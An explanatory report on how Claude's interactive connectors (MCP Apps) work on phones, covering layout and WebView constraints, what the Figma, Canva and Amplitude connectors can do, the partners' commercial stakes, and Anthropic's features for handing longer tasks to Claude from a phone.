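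Anthropic backs the advice to some extent by telling developers that interactive connectors must meet additional design, security and testing requirements, and by pointing them to its directory submission rules. A company that builds a custom connector for its own staff can ignore the advice, but it can't change how the phone app behaves.

### A web page inside a phone app

In a browser, the Claude conversation is a web page, so Claude can put an MCP App in an iframe, a frame that holds one web page inside another. A phone app needs a component from the operating system to display web content. Claude uses this component, called WKWebView on iOS and WebView on Android, to show the MCP App within the conversation. The page and the host exchange the same messages as on a computer.

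A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Design guidelines* contrasts this arrangement with the sandboxed iframe on the web. The current version names the same two components but drops the contrast. Anthropic's user help page says in-chat views run in sandboxed iframes, with no exception for phones. Both accounts may be accurate, since a WebView can contain an iframe.

Apple's WKWebView and Android's WebView use different browser engines, the software that turns HTML into a picture on the screen. WKWebView uses WebKit, the engine in Safari, and WebView uses the engine in Chrome. A page can work in one and fail in the other, so a developer has to test both.

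Failures are easier to diagnose on an iPhone than on Android, at least with Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, which has no instructions for Android. The developer connects the iPhone to a Mac and opens Safari's Web Inspector, which shows the page's errors, its network requests and the position of each element. The guide also describes a similar method for Claude Desktop.

### Camera, microphone and location

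In July 2026, according to Anthropic, an MCP App could not use a phone's camera, microphone or location. By 1 December, Anthropic had relaxed the rule for iPhones.

| Feature | iOS, July 2026 | iOS, December 2026 | Android, July and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No | Yes, if the user allows it | No |
| Microphone | No | Yes, if the user allows it | No |
| Location | No | Not stated | No |

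The current guidelines don't mention location on iOS, so the July restriction may still apply. An app that lists nearby restaurants may not be able to get the phone's location, so the user may have to type the name of a neighbourhood.

To use an iPhone's camera or microphone, the page must list the feature in a field called `_meta.ui.permissions`, and the user must then allow it. A page that embeds another website can't use either feature, even if the user agrees.

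Claude on a phone doesn't report to the page which of these features are available. A page that checks the usual field before showing a camera button would therefore not show the button on an iPhone, even though the camera is available. Anthropic advises developers to skip the check, call the browser's camera function (`getUserMedia`) and handle a refusal.

An expenses service could let an employee photograph a receipt inside the conversation on an iPhone. This would not work on an Android phone, so the service would need an alternative there, such as asking the employee to type the amount.

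### Room for fingers

Phone designers measure layouts in points, a unit that keeps a button at roughly the same physical size on screens with different pixel densities. Anthropic requires an MCP App to work at any width from 320 points up to a tablet's. The first iPhones were 320 points wide, while many recent ones are 390 or more.

The app always fills the width Claude gives it. Developers can't assume a few standard screen sizes, so they write layout rules that respond to the container's width. Anthropic also asks them to avoid fixed-width layouts and to leave out side margins, which waste space on a phone.

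Anything the user can tap should measure at least 44 by 44 points, or about 7 millimetres square on a recent iPhone. A fingertip covers much more of the screen than a mouse pointer, so small or crowded controls lead to mistaken taps. Anthropic attributes the figure to Apple's and Google's design guidance, although Google's Material Design recommends 48. Developers should also leave space between controls, prefer large buttons to small text links, and put the main buttons towards the bottom of the screen, where a thumb can reach them.

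An MCP App normally appears in the conversation as an inline card, a compact form that should have no more than two actions and four or five data points. Anthropic wants cards to focus on a task such as checking a status or confirming a message. The limit on actions also suits the width of a phone. On the narrowest screen, two buttons side by side can each be almost 160 points wide, but three would each be about 105, which is tight for a label such as "Mark complete".

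Menus are unsuitable because they open beyond the control the user tapped, so the edge of the card can cut them off or they can overlap Claude's own controls. Anthropic recommends options that are always visible, such as a row of buttons marked "Week", "Month" and "Quarter". These take up more room than a menu, so a card has space for only a few choices.

Search results and other sets of similar items can go in a carousel, a row of cards that the user swipes sideways. Anthropic suggests three to eight items, each with an image, a title, up to three lines of detail and at most one button. Part of the next card should show at the edge of the screen so the user can see there are more.

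### Keeping controls clear of the message box

Claude's navigation bar and message box can cover parts of the page. The part that remains usable is called the safe area. A button outside it may be partly visible, but the user can't press it.

The host gives the page four measurements in pixels, `top`, `right`, `bottom` and `left`, which the page adds as padding at the matching edges. If `bottom` is 120, the last button has to end at least 120 pixels above the page's lower edge. These measurements matter most in full screen, where the page fills the phone screen and Claude lays the message box and navigation bar over it.

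On a phone, an inline card has a border by default, and the padding inside it provides most of the necessary space. The same card has no border on the web. A developer who removes the border on phones, perhaps so that a carousel can reach the edges of the screen, has to apply the measurements in the page's own code.

Claude also supplies the page with its colours, fonts and text sizes, in both light and dark versions. If a developer sets the text to black instead of using the supplied colour, the card may be unreadable in dark mode. While the data loads, the page should show grey shapes laid out like the finished content, so that nothing shifts when the data appears.

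### Why a swipe moves the conversation

On a laptop, a user can scroll a table inside a page, then move the pointer off the table to scroll the page itself. A phone has no pointer, so if a card filled most of the screen and scrolled on its own, upward swipes would move the card's contents and the user could have trouble getting back to the conversation.

Anthropic prevents this by sending vertical swipes to the conversation, even when they begin on a card. Taps and sideways swipes still go to the card, so the user can press a button or browse a carousel. The user can also drag a map in a card sideways, but dragging it up scrolls the conversation instead.

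Since the user can't scroll within a card, the card has to be tall enough to show all its content. But a table with hundreds of rows would push the rest of the conversation far off the screen, so Claude limits a card's height and cuts off anything beyond the limit. Anthropic's guidelines don't give the maximum height.

The Model Context Protocol's *design guidelines*, which apply to any AI application that supports MCP Apps, describe the height limit in most applications as high. An application can also fix the height of the frame. The guidelines therefore advise developers to design the inline view first and treat full screen as an addition for editors, maps and large data sets.

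A page that needs vertical scrolling must request full screen by sending `ui/request-display-mode`. Before showing a full-screen button, it should check which modes the host supports. Claude currently offers inline and full screen. In July, Anthropic also listed a picture-in-picture mode, which the current guidelines omit.

In full screen, the user can scroll the page and still type to Claude in the message box. A close button in the app's header returns the user to the same place in the conversation.

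The developer has to provide a way to open the app in full screen, such as a button or a card that expands when tapped. On the web and desktop, Claude adds its own expand button above apps that support full screen, if the account has the new side panel. Anthropic mentions no such button for phones, so if the developer doesn't provide a way to expand the card, phone users may not have one.

### Adapting a dashboard

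Suppose a company's sales-reporting service has a 1,280-pixel-wide dashboard designed for laptops. Three dropdown filters for region, period and salesperson run down the left side. The main area has a line chart at the top and a nine-column table of 400 orders below it.

On a phone 390 points wide and 844 tall, nine equal columns would each be about 43 points wide, enough for perhaps six digits. If each row were 44 points high, so that the user could tap it, the table would be 17,600 points long, or more than 20 screens. Claude would cut most of it off.

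The developer can start with the inline card, which might fit four data points and two buttons without scrolling. The data points could be this month's sales, the change from last month, the number of orders and the best-selling region. One button could open the dashboard in full screen, and the other could ask Claude to explain the change.

In full screen, the developer can put the chart and the table on separate tabs. The laptop version shows order totals when the pointer hovers over the chart. A touchscreen has no pointer, so the phone version has to show them after a tap.

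The filters need different treatments:

- **Period** has three options, which fit in a row of buttons.
- **Region** has five options and an "All" button. Six buttons across the screen are each 65 points wide at most, so the labels must be short.
- **Salesperson** has 60 names, too many to show as buttons. The user can type "Only show Maria's orders" in the message box.

Anthropic recommends that all MCP Apps handle sorting and filtering of data already on the screen in the page, and leave typed requests and anything that needs interpretation to the chat. After the request about Maria, Claude may have to run the report again and display a new table, unless the service supports the newer functions that let Claude change an open page. Anthropic advises against floating panels in full screen, so the period and region buttons can sit in a section that collapses when not in use.

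The developer could show three of the table's columns, such as customer, amount and status. Tapping a row would expand it to show the other six values. At 25 rows a page, 400 orders fill 16 pages. The interface can request each page from the service when the user reaches it, which keeps the first result small.

The message box and header take up part of the screen. If the host reported 100 pixels at the top and 120 at the bottom, 624 of the 844 points would remain, enough for 14 rows if there were no filters or tabs. The "Next page" button has to stay within that area too.

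Turning the phone sideways would give each of the nine columns about 90 points, so the full table could fit. But the screen would then be only 390 points high, enough for eight rows without the header and message box, and fewer with them. Landscape is therefore useful for comparing columns but awkward for browsing a long list.

The service should also store the user's filters on its own server, because the page loses them when it reloads.

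On a computer, a dashboard that fits a phone will also fit Claude's new side panel, which can be as narrow as about 320 pixels. The dashboard has to choose its layout by the available width, because it receives the same full-screen setting whether it fills a narrow panel or a whole monitor.

### Requests that fail only on iPhones

A well-fitted page can still appear broken on an iPhone when the same page works on a laptop. Anthropic traces one such failure to the `Referer` header, a line that a browser adds to a request to identify the page it came from. (The misspelling is part of the web standard.)

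Some companies' servers check this header and accept requests only from approved pages, which stops other websites from using their images or data. To limit tracking, WebKit leaves the header out when a page on iOS requests a file from another domain, so the server finds no approved page in the request and rejects it. The check may also be in a firewall or in a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of files close to users, so the app's developer may not know it exists.

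If the blocked file is a logo, the user sees the chart without it. If the file contains the code that draws the chart, the chart may not appear.

To fix the problem, the company has to check the `Origin` header instead. That header identifies only the domain that made the request, and WebKit still sends it. An MCP App in Claude has an origin that ends in `.claudemcpcontent.com`, so Anthropic tells developers to accept requests from any origin with that ending.

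The server must also return a matching `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header. Browsers check this header before letting a page read data from another domain. Without it, WebKit would block the page from reading the response, even if the server accepted the request and sent the data.

The fault affects only requests that go directly from the phone to the company's server. Tool calls go through Anthropic's servers and don't depend on WebKit. A developer who can't change the firewall could therefore fetch the data with a tool call, although the page's images and scripts might still need the fix. Users can do little except open the conversation on another device and report the fault to the service.

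### What the November 2026 upgrade left to computers

Most of the layout rules are meant for small pages that a service builds for a particular task. Since the November upgrade, Anthropic's partners have been able to embed their existing applications instead. According to Anthropic's *Articles*, a list of the company's posts, the aim is to let the user and Claude work in the same tool on the same screen.

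Cornelißen names Asana, Canva, Carta, Dropbox, monday.com, Smartsheet, Vercel and Webflow as launch partners, and mentions Box and HubSpot among other examples. When a board or spreadsheet is open beside the conversation, Claude's changes appear in it as Claude makes them. Users can also open a tool from Claude's menu instead of asking for it in a message. The features are in public preview.

| Feature | Phone apps | Web and desktop |
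|---|---|---|
| Inline cards and carousels | Yes | Yes |
| Full screen for an MCP App | Yes | Yes |
| Side panel next to the chat | No | Rolling out |
| A service's full site | No | Rolling out |
| Opening a tool from Claude's menu | No | Rolling out |
| Pinning a tool to the sidebar | No | Rolling out |

Ordinary MCP Apps can fill a phone's screen, and Anthropic's guidelines of 1 December explain how to design for this. Cornelißen lists full screen among the features missing from phones, which is probably true of the new full-site views.

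Many people on computers don't have the new features either. Anthropic is releasing them to accounts with the new version of Claude that combines chat and Cowork, but warns developers that having that version doesn't guarantee access. Connectors in the directory also need a Verified listing to use embedded sites and menu entries. Even if a Community connector shows its full site when its developer tests it as a custom connector, people who install it from the directory won't see that site.

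In its present form, the side panel would be hard to fit on a phone. It opens at about half the width of the chat area, which would be about 195 points on a phone 390 points wide, well below the 320 that Anthropic tells developers to design for. A tablet has more room, but Anthropic doesn't treat tablets separately in its list of what the mobile apps lack.

The Claude mobile app doesn't offer full-site views, and Anthropic hasn't explained why. The phone's width doesn't rule them out, since a site could fill the screen as an MCP App does. But many office applications have editors designed for a wide window and a mouse, and their buttons would be just as small inside Claude. Someone who needs the full Notion editor on a phone still has to leave Claude and open Notion.

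Pinning matters less on a phone, where the service's own app may already be on the home screen. Anthropic saves pins separately for each browser, so a tool pinned on the web isn't even pinned in Claude Desktop.

On 25 November, Anthropic's help page still described the side panel, full-site views and pinning as unavailable on mobile "yet", and its developer overview of 3 December announced no phone version. Anthropic's instructions for phones already bar views that embed a website from using an iPhone's camera or microphone. This is a faint hint that a phone version may come, because the rule would have little purpose if such views were never going to run on iPhones.

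## What users can do with Figma, Canva, Amplitude and the other tools

Tool calls from phones and computers go through the same Anthropic servers, so the same functions should be available on both. The functions vary much more between services. Canva lets Claude rewrite the text on a poster, while most of the functions Anthropic lists for Figma only read files. Some of Amplitude's functions deal with the switches that turn features on and off in a live product.

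### Figma

Designers use Figma to draw the screens of apps and websites. The same company makes FigJam, an online whiteboard for diagrams and sticky notes.

Anthropic's January post promoted the Figma connector for making diagrams in FigJam. Anthropic's help page gives its purpose as "Review and annotate designs", and publicity for the phone update mentioned exploring them. The connector's directory page, Anthropic's *Figma*, lists nine tools, which settle most of the question:

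| Tool | What Claude can do with it |
|---|---|
| `generate_diagram` | Draw a flow chart, Gantt chart or other diagram in FigJam |
| `get_figjam` | Read a FigJam board |
| `get_design_context` | Read a design's layout and components, usually to turn them into code |
| `get_metadata` | Read basic facts about the parts of a design |
| `get_variable_defs` | Read a design's variables, such as its colours |
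| `get_code_connect_map` | See which of a company's code components match parts of a design |
| `get_screenshot` | Get a description of a screenshot |
| `create_design_system_rules` | Write rules for turning the company's designs into code |
| `whoami` | Check the user's Figma account |

Claude can therefore make diagrams and explore a design by reading it and answering questions about it. None of the nine tools adds a comment or note to a design file, so this list includes no tool for the "annotate" function that the help page mentions.

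Figma's instructions for AI agents also mention `use_figma`, which can create, edit and delete parts of a file, and describe how an agent can start a new design or FigJam file. Neither function is in Anthropic's directory, but the directory can lag behind the servers, as it does for Slack, so some users may have them anyway. Users can check the connector's tools in their Claude settings.

Claude gets only a description of a Figma screenshot, so it may miss a visual problem that a person would see at once. If a user asks whether a caption is too pale, Claude may have to work from the design's colour values.

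Diagrams are the best use of the Figma connector on a phone. Nicastro reports in *Figma Integrates Anthropic’s Claude to Generate Diagrams Inside FigJam* that Claude can work from images, screenshots and PDFs as well as written prompts. A shop manager who has sketched the refund process on a whiteboard could photograph it and ask Claude for a flow chart. Claude would read the photo and call `generate_diagram`, and the chart would appear in the conversation.

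If the chart lacks a step, such as approval for large refunds, Claude will probably have to draw a new chart, because none of the nine tools can change an existing diagram. The manager has to open FigJam to move a box or work on the chart with colleagues.

According to Figma's instructions, its diagram tool can't draw some types of diagram, including pie charts, mind maps, Venn diagrams and timelines, and the agent should tell the user so instead of trying. That rules out many photographed brainstorms, which tend to be mind maps. Someone who wants a timeline can ask for a Gantt chart, which shows tasks as bars along a calendar.

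People on Figma's free Starter plan may run out of requests quickly. *Rate Limits and Access Tiers*, a third-party guide, gives the limit as six requests a month and says generating code for a single component takes at least three. If diagrams count towards the limit, a few attempts at the refund chart could use up the month's requests. The guide's figure is from March 2026, and Figma may have changed the limit since.

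Anthropic's directory has a second Figma connector, but it runs through Figma's desktop program and needs a design file open there, so someone with only a phone can't use it.

### Canva

The Canva connector can edit and resize designs, although Anthropic's directory page for it, *Canva*, doesn't list tools for either. The 17 tools on that page are for finding, generating, importing, exporting, organising and commenting on designs. Canva's own guide covers editing and resizing, and lists a tool in Claude called `edit_design`. The guide is better evidence than the directory page because it describes the tools in Claude specifically.

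Claude can search a user's designs by title or content, read the text and images on each page, and fetch the presenter notes from a slide deck. It can also read each element's position and transparency. It can create, copy and merge designs, sort them into folders, and export them as PDF, PNG, MP4 or PowerPoint files.

Canva's tools let Claude read comments, reply to them and add new ones, which the listed Figma tools do not. Anthropic also offers a Canva plugin, a set of ready-made instructions that Claude can use to read the comments on a design and make the changes colleagues have asked for.

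Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits* lists a separate tool for each step of an edit, but Claude does all the steps with two. It uses `read_design` to read the design and start an editing transaction, a group of changes that take effect together. It then uses `edit_design` to make the changes, look at a thumbnail of the edited page, and commit or cancel the transaction.

When a user asks for a new design, Canva's server produces candidates, and a separate tool turns the chosen one into an editable file. Interactive cards suit the choosing step because pictures are easier to compare than descriptions. Anthropic's January post describes users creating a presentation outline and then adjusting its branding and design in the conversation.

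The connector works with every kind of Canva account, but some functions need a paid plan:

| Function | Canva Free | Paid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Search, read, comment and edit | Yes | Yes |
| Generate a design with AI | Yes | Yes |
| Resize a design | Limited trial | Pro and above |
| Export | Standard quality | Better quality, with transparent backgrounds, on Pro and above |
| Search the team's brand templates | No | Yes |
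| Fill a template with data automatically | No | Canva's pages disagree |

Canva gives three different answers about which plans include automatic filling, a feature that could turn a guest list into personalised invitations. The guide to actions lists it for Enterprise only, the developer page for Pro and above, and the page on connecting an assistant for every plan except Free and Pro Lite. On that last page, Canva also says it will introduce usage limits later, which suggests that it has widened access and not yet updated the other pages, so a Pro subscriber has good reason to try the feature.

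Generating a design may use some of the monthly AI allowance in the user's Canva plan, on top of any limit on Claude messages. A team's administrator can switch off AI generation or the whole connector. Switching off the connector also stops existing connections from working.

A parent organising a school fair might learn on the bus that the date has changed. The parent could type, "Change the date on the fair poster to Sunday 14 June, make an Instagram story version and give me a PDF for the printer." Claude would find the poster, change the date, resize a copy to 1,080 by 1,920 pixels and export the updated poster as a PDF.

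On a free account, resizing depends on the limited trial. On any plan, the export may fail with the error `license_required` if the poster contains premium elements, such as a paid illustration. A landscape poster won't always fit a tall screen neatly. Claude can try to fix the layout, but fine adjustments are easier in Canva, where the parent can drag the picture into place. Canva tells users to open the design there for anything their assistant can't do.

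### Amplitude

Anthropic's directory lists 24 tools for Amplitude, more than for Figma or Canva. They cover charts, dashboards, notebooks, data about individual users, and session replays (recordings of how someone moved through an app or website). The connector can "read and modify Amplitude content" with the user's own permissions, according to Amplitude's guide. Any existing customer can use it, but someone whose company doesn't use Amplitude would have no data to view.

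Some tool names, such as `manage_amp_events`, `use_amp_experiments` and `use_amp_flags`, suggest that Claude can do more than read data, but they don't make clear whether it can change events, experiments or flags. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of an app on or off for chosen users without a new release. If Claude can change flags, one message from a phone could alter an app for thousands of people, so it makes sense to require approval for `use_amp_flags`.

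Amplitude's documentation describes charts more clearly than any other interface. Anthropic's help page also advertises interactive dashboards, but `render_amplitude_chart` is the only tool in the list whose name refers to drawing. Claude may therefore show a dashboard as separate charts or describe it in text.

The connector is most useful on a phone for a first look at a problem. On a Monday morning train, the manager of a shopping app might ask, "Did checkouts fall after Friday's Android release?" Claude can chart the daily checkout counts for Android and iOS. If only the Android line drops, the manager can ask whether an experiment or feature flag changed on Friday.

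The answer might still mislead, because Amplitude only counts the events an app sends it. If Friday's release accidentally stopped sending the checkout event, the line would fall even though people were still buying. The manager could compare the chart with payment records, but an engineer would have to fix the release. Amplitude's guide says the connector isn't a way to send events, and directs developers to its software development kit and a separate API instead.

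Claude can also fetch information about a session replay and its timeline, which could show that a customer pressed "Pay" four times. The manager would probably have to open Amplitude to watch the recording, though.

### Asana, Slack, Box, Clay, Hex and monday.com

Anthropic's January post and help page describe the other six launch services in a line or two each. "Not described" in the table means that neither page mentions such a function, but the service may offer one. The Slack row also uses Slack's documentation.

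| Service | Read | Create | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana (task manager) | Project boards and task status | Projects, tasks and timelines | Tick off tasks and update their status |
| Slack (workplace chat) | Conversations | Drafts, messages and channels | Add emoji reactions, but not edit or delete messages |
| Box (file storage) | Search for files, preview documents and ask about their contents | Not described | Not described |
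| Clay (sales research) | Company size, funding, and contacts' email addresses and phone numbers | Drafts of personal messages to contacts | "Manage contacts", with no details |
| Hex (data analysis) | Data and notebooks | Answers with charts, tables and citations | Not described |
| monday.com (project management) | Progress on projects | Not described | Update boards and assign tasks |

Asana and monday.com suit a phone best, since marking a task as done or assigning it to a colleague takes one tap or a short sentence. Box is useful for finding a contract before a meeting, although a long one would be tedious to read in a chat window. Clay can draft a message to a potential customer, but neither page mentions sending it, so the salesperson may have to copy the text into an email.

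### What the tool makers gain and what they risk

These companies gave Anthropic access to their products because the connectors help them reach people who already have Claude open. Amplitude advertises its server with the slogan "Product data where you work" and lists Claude, Cursor, ChatGPT and Codex as places to use it. Canva similarly offers developers a way to let their users reach its design functions from AI tools they already have.

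The makers can also use the chat to sell paid plans. Users need an account with the service, and the maker decides what each plan includes. If someone with a free Canva account tries to use a brand template through Claude, an upgrade message appears. Figma's Starter plan allows only a few calls a month, which lets people try the connector but gives them a reason to pay for more.

The companies behind these tools don't have to depend on Anthropic alone, since MCP Apps aren't tied to Claude. TechInformed sees a strategic purpose in how Anthropic advertises this. Canva already supports ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as well as Claude, so it could steer customers elsewhere if Anthropic treated it badly.

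The risk for these companies is that people stop opening their apps. Canva controls its app's home page and can show a new feature there to everyone who comes to edit a poster, but a customer who asks Claude to change the poster's date sees little besides the poster. A manager who gets the weekly figures in a chat may also wonder whether the team needs so many Amplitude accounts.

Anthropic learns from this traffic too, because it collects the arguments and results of tool calls. It could use this data to see which of a partner's functions people use most and where those functions fail. There's no evidence that Anthropic has used the data to plan competing products, but a partner would have reason to worry that it might.

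Cameron Adams, co-founder and chief product officer of Canva, now calls it an AI company that happens to do design, according to The News International's *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (2026). He has also urged brands to look beyond the biggest AI models, according to John's *Why Canva hit the brakes on its new AI features* (2026). That advice suits Canva commercially, since it sells its own AI features and benefits if customers don't start every design in a general assistant.

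Figma also said in its third-quarter results that it had widened access to the AI tools in its own product without raising prices, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (2026). Figma measures use of these tools in AI credits, and the number of people using credits each week grew by nearly 50% at its higher-spending customers. Figma's in-house model also doubled its share of the work, which should make the company less dependent on outside AI suppliers.

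The shares fell 7% after hours, even though the results beat analysts' estimates. One evening's trading isn't enough to tell whether investors were worried about Claude, the cost of giving away more AI or something else.

### Anthropic's competing products

Since the phone update, Anthropic has released its own versions of several things its partners sell.

| Anthropic product | Released | What it makes | Partners with similar products |
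|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Design | April 2026 | Mockups, one-page documents and other visuals | Canva, Figma |
| Claude Dashboards, now Claude Data | October 2026 | Charts and dashboards from company data | Amplitude, Hex |
| Claude Whiteboards | November 2026 | Shared boards for planning and brainstorming | Figma (FigJam) |
| Claude Sheets | November 2026 | Shared spreadsheets | monday.com, to some extent |

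Claude Design came out in the same month as connectors for Adobe, Blender and other creative software, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic launches Claude connectors for Adobe, Blender, Ableton and other creative software*. It began as a separate tool, but in September Anthropic announced plans to move it into Claude's main interface, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Fold Claude AI Features into One Interface, Launches Document Tools* (2026). It now competes more directly with the connectors, because users can ask Claude for a poster in an ordinary conversation without connecting Canva.

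Claude Data overlaps closely with Amplitude. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) suggests using it to compare this week's signups with last month's, a standard use of Amplitude. Claude Data reads from data platforms such as Snowflake and BigQuery, so if a company keeps a copy of its user data there, Claude can chart it without Amplitude. Each chart shows the query behind it, so a user can check what Claude counted.

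Amplitude still has an advantage where it collects the data and stores the definition of each event, but Anthropic has a beta feature that lets Claude Data use definitions a company's data team has certified.

In its November announcement, Anthropic also encourages people to ask Claude for custom tools, including an account tracker and a project status board. A small team could use such a board instead of paying for Asana or monday.com. In the same announcement, Anthropic invites partners to embed their whole applications in Claude, so it is seeking partnerships with these companies while competing with them.

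*Claude now has its own workplace tools* (Simons, 2026) presents Sheets, Whiteboards and Data as a challenge to Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. But many Figma and Canva customers may notice more overlap with the tools they already use, since a team that plans on a Claude whiteboard has less need for FigJam.

Anthropic says its tools make a first version and partners' tools take it further. Users can send a dashboard to Amplitude or Hex for deeper analysis, and Anthropic's *Claude Design* page describes exporting work to Canva and Adobe. The page also includes endorsements from other companies, including Miro. Its product chief, Jeff Chow, welcomes ideas that start in Claude Design and move to Miro's shared canvas for teams to refine. These endorsements are advertising, but the exports do send some work to partners.

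They also let Anthropic serve the user before its partners do. A user who is happy with Claude's first version doesn't export it, and partners get the jobs that need more work.

### Whether chat will replace the apps

People who open Figma or Amplitude once a week often want a single fact or a small change, and they may not remember where to find it. Typing a sentence is easier for them than learning a menu. Claude can also combine services. In one of Anthropic's examples, it finds a business's weakest month in QuickBooks, plans a promotion, makes the artwork in Canva and prepares the campaign in HubSpot. That would save a good deal of trouble on a phone, where moving text and pictures between three apps is tedious.

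In mid-September, Anthropic added its own tools for making documents, slide decks and designs to every Claude conversation. By 8 October, people had made more than 45 million of these in Claude, or about two million a day. The total shows that many people are willing to start this kind of work in a chat, but not how many kept what they made or would otherwise have used Canva.

One argument for full applications is that some jobs are hard to put into words. Claude may need several attempts to "move the logo up a bit", while a designer can drag it to the right place in a second. An analyst may not know what to ask until they have looked through a dozen charts. Teams also need somewhere to keep shared files, comments and permissions, and a conversation doesn't do that well.

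Anthropic's own products support this argument. The company gave Claude Design controls for dragging, resizing and aligning elements because describing every change in a message would be slow. It then let partners bring their full editors into Claude, which it would not have needed to do if small cards and typed requests were enough.

The full editors will probably survive, but people may increasingly open them from Claude. For Canva or Figma, that would be better than losing the work to Claude Design but worse than having customers come to them directly. Anthropic would also control the menu people choose tools from.

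This change has gone less far on phones, where Claude can't yet open a partner's full site. Claude can take over quick jobs there, such as changing a date or checking a figure, but anyone who wants to rearrange a poster by hand still has to open Canva.

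## Handing longer tasks to Claude from the phone

Phone users can now give Claude a whole job, such as a weekly report, and look at the result later. Claude collects the figures, compares them with the previous week's and puts them on slides. This takes longer than a small edit like changing the date on a poster, which the user can watch Claude make in a minute.

Claude Cowork handles these longer jobs by planning the work, dividing it into steps and carrying them out without waiting for a new message each time. Anthropic introduced it on 12 January 2026 for Max subscribers with a Mac. At first it ran only on the user's own computer and had no link to the phone app. Anthropic has since added three features that phone users can combine. The table compares them with an interactive connector.

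| Route | Where the work runs | Must a computer be on? | What Claude can reach | How the user checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive connector | Anthropic's servers and the connected service | No | Connected services | Looks at the chart or card in the conversation |
| Dispatch | The user's computer | Yes | Connected services and the computer's files and apps | Reads the outcome on the phone, or every step on the computer |
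| Computer use | The user's computer, through its screen | Yes | Apps the user has approved | Opens the finished file or the app itself |
| Cowork in the cloud | Anthropic's servers | Only for files and apps on that computer | Connected services and the web | Opens the session on any device |

### Dispatch

Dispatch came out on 17 March 2026, eight days before the phone app gained interactive connectors. Max subscribers got it first, and Pro subscribers followed over the next two days. The user sets it up in Claude Desktop and the phone app, and both then show the same continuous conversation with Claude. The phone only carries messages to and from the computer where the work is done, which has to stay awake and online with Claude Desktop open.

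A Dispatch agent breaks each request into smaller tasks and runs programming work in Claude Code and office work in Cowork. When the tasks finish, Claude sends the result, such as a spreadsheet or a memo, and the phone shows a notification. The user can open any task on the computer to read its full transcript.

Dispatch can use things that the phone can't open, such as files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* gives the example of a summary report drawn from a spreadsheet. Claude uses the connectors and folders that the user has set up in Cowork, so the user doesn't have to set them up again on the phone. But users can't start a second conversation, so unrelated tasks, such as a sales report and a travel booking, have to share one.

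If a task needs permission, Claude sends the request to the user. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a request that goes unanswered for ten minutes counts as refused, and the task continues without that action. One missed notification therefore doesn't hold up the whole job, but a user who sits through a long meeting may come back to an incomplete result.

Anthropic has since closed Dispatch to new users. Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, found the restriction in Anthropic's help pages in September and noted that the launch announcement didn't mention it. Existing users can keep Dispatch for now, and Anthropic directs everyone else to Cowork in the cloud.

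### Computer use

On 23 March, Anthropic made Claude able to operate programs on the user's computer. Claude takes screenshots to see what is on the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) promotes the feature as a companion to Dispatch, with examples such as preparing a morning briefing while the user is on a train.

Claude first looks for a connector, then tries a browser, and operates other programs on the screen only if neither works. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains this order with the example of Slack, where fetching messages through the connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and leads to more errors. Computer use is therefore mainly for programs that have no connector, such as a company's in-house dashboard.

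Claude asks before using an app for the first time. Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps by default, including trading platforms, and users can block others. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows, so someone else can keep using the computer.

A phone user who wasn't watching the computer screen can't easily tell whether Claude read it correctly. If Claude copies a number from the wrong column, the finished report may still look fine. The user would have to open the original program to find the mistake, and they may not be able to do that until they are back at the computer.

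Computer use began as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers and is now in beta. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported that it worked only on macOS at launch. Anthropic's March post now lists Windows too, so the company has probably edited the post. Team and Enterprise customers are getting computer use gradually, and only in the version of Claude that combines chat and Cowork.

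### Cowork in the cloud

Both features work from the phone only if someone has left a computer running. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic removed that requirement for most Cowork tasks by moving them to its own servers and making Cowork available on the web and phones. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) reported that tasks would run in the cloud by default.

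A user can start a task on a laptop, close the lid and follow the task's progress from the phone. Claude notifies the user when it finishes or has a question, and the user can redirect the work from any device. Scheduled tasks, which Cowork had offered since February, no longer need a computer to be awake. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of a task scheduled for 6 am on a Monday, in which Claude prepares for a client meeting, writes a briefing and leaves a follow-up email as a draft.

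Max subscribers got access to Cowork on their phones first. Anthropic promised it to the other plans "over the next several weeks", suggesting August, but its release notes don't record when each plan got it. All paid plans now include Cowork on phones, although it is still in beta for Team plans and an owner has to enable it for Enterprise accounts.

Until 6 October, Anthropic still let Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers choose to run new Cowork tasks on their own computers. It now tells people who want their work to stay on their own machine to use Claude Code.

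Claude still needs the desktop app to reach anything stored or installed on the computer. To use a file from a folder the user has connected, it fetches a copy through the app, which has to be open. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, Claude can reach those folders only if the user started the session on the desktop or scheduled it. A new session started on the phone can't open a spreadsheet on the office computer, even if the desktop app is running there. Dispatch could do this, so its closure leaves new subscribers without that ability.

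During a session on the phone, Claude can still operate the computer's browser and other programs if the desktop app is open. Connectors that run on the computer also need the app. Phones can preview the files Claude makes, but Anthropic lists Cowork's artifacts, such as interactive dashboards, only for the web and desktop. A user who plans to read a report on the phone can ask for a file or a Canva design instead.

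It also helps to tell Claude which files to keep. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, the files Claude delivers remain in the account, but its other working files aren't kept after the session. If Claude calculates a conversion rate in a temporary spreadsheet and delivers only the slides, the user may be unable to check the calculation later.

### Chat and Cowork become one

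Users used to choose "Chat" or "Cowork" in the message box before typing a request. On 16 September, Anthropic began replacing the two with a single kind of conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page, each conversation starts as a chat and uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* that the Team and Free plans would get the new version after Pro and Max. It became generally available to Enterprise customers on 23 October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Anthropic's guides don't yet list the Free plan, so although Free users can open an Amplitude chart on the phone, they can't give Claude an hour's work with the figures. Users can't switch back to the old version once their account has the new one.

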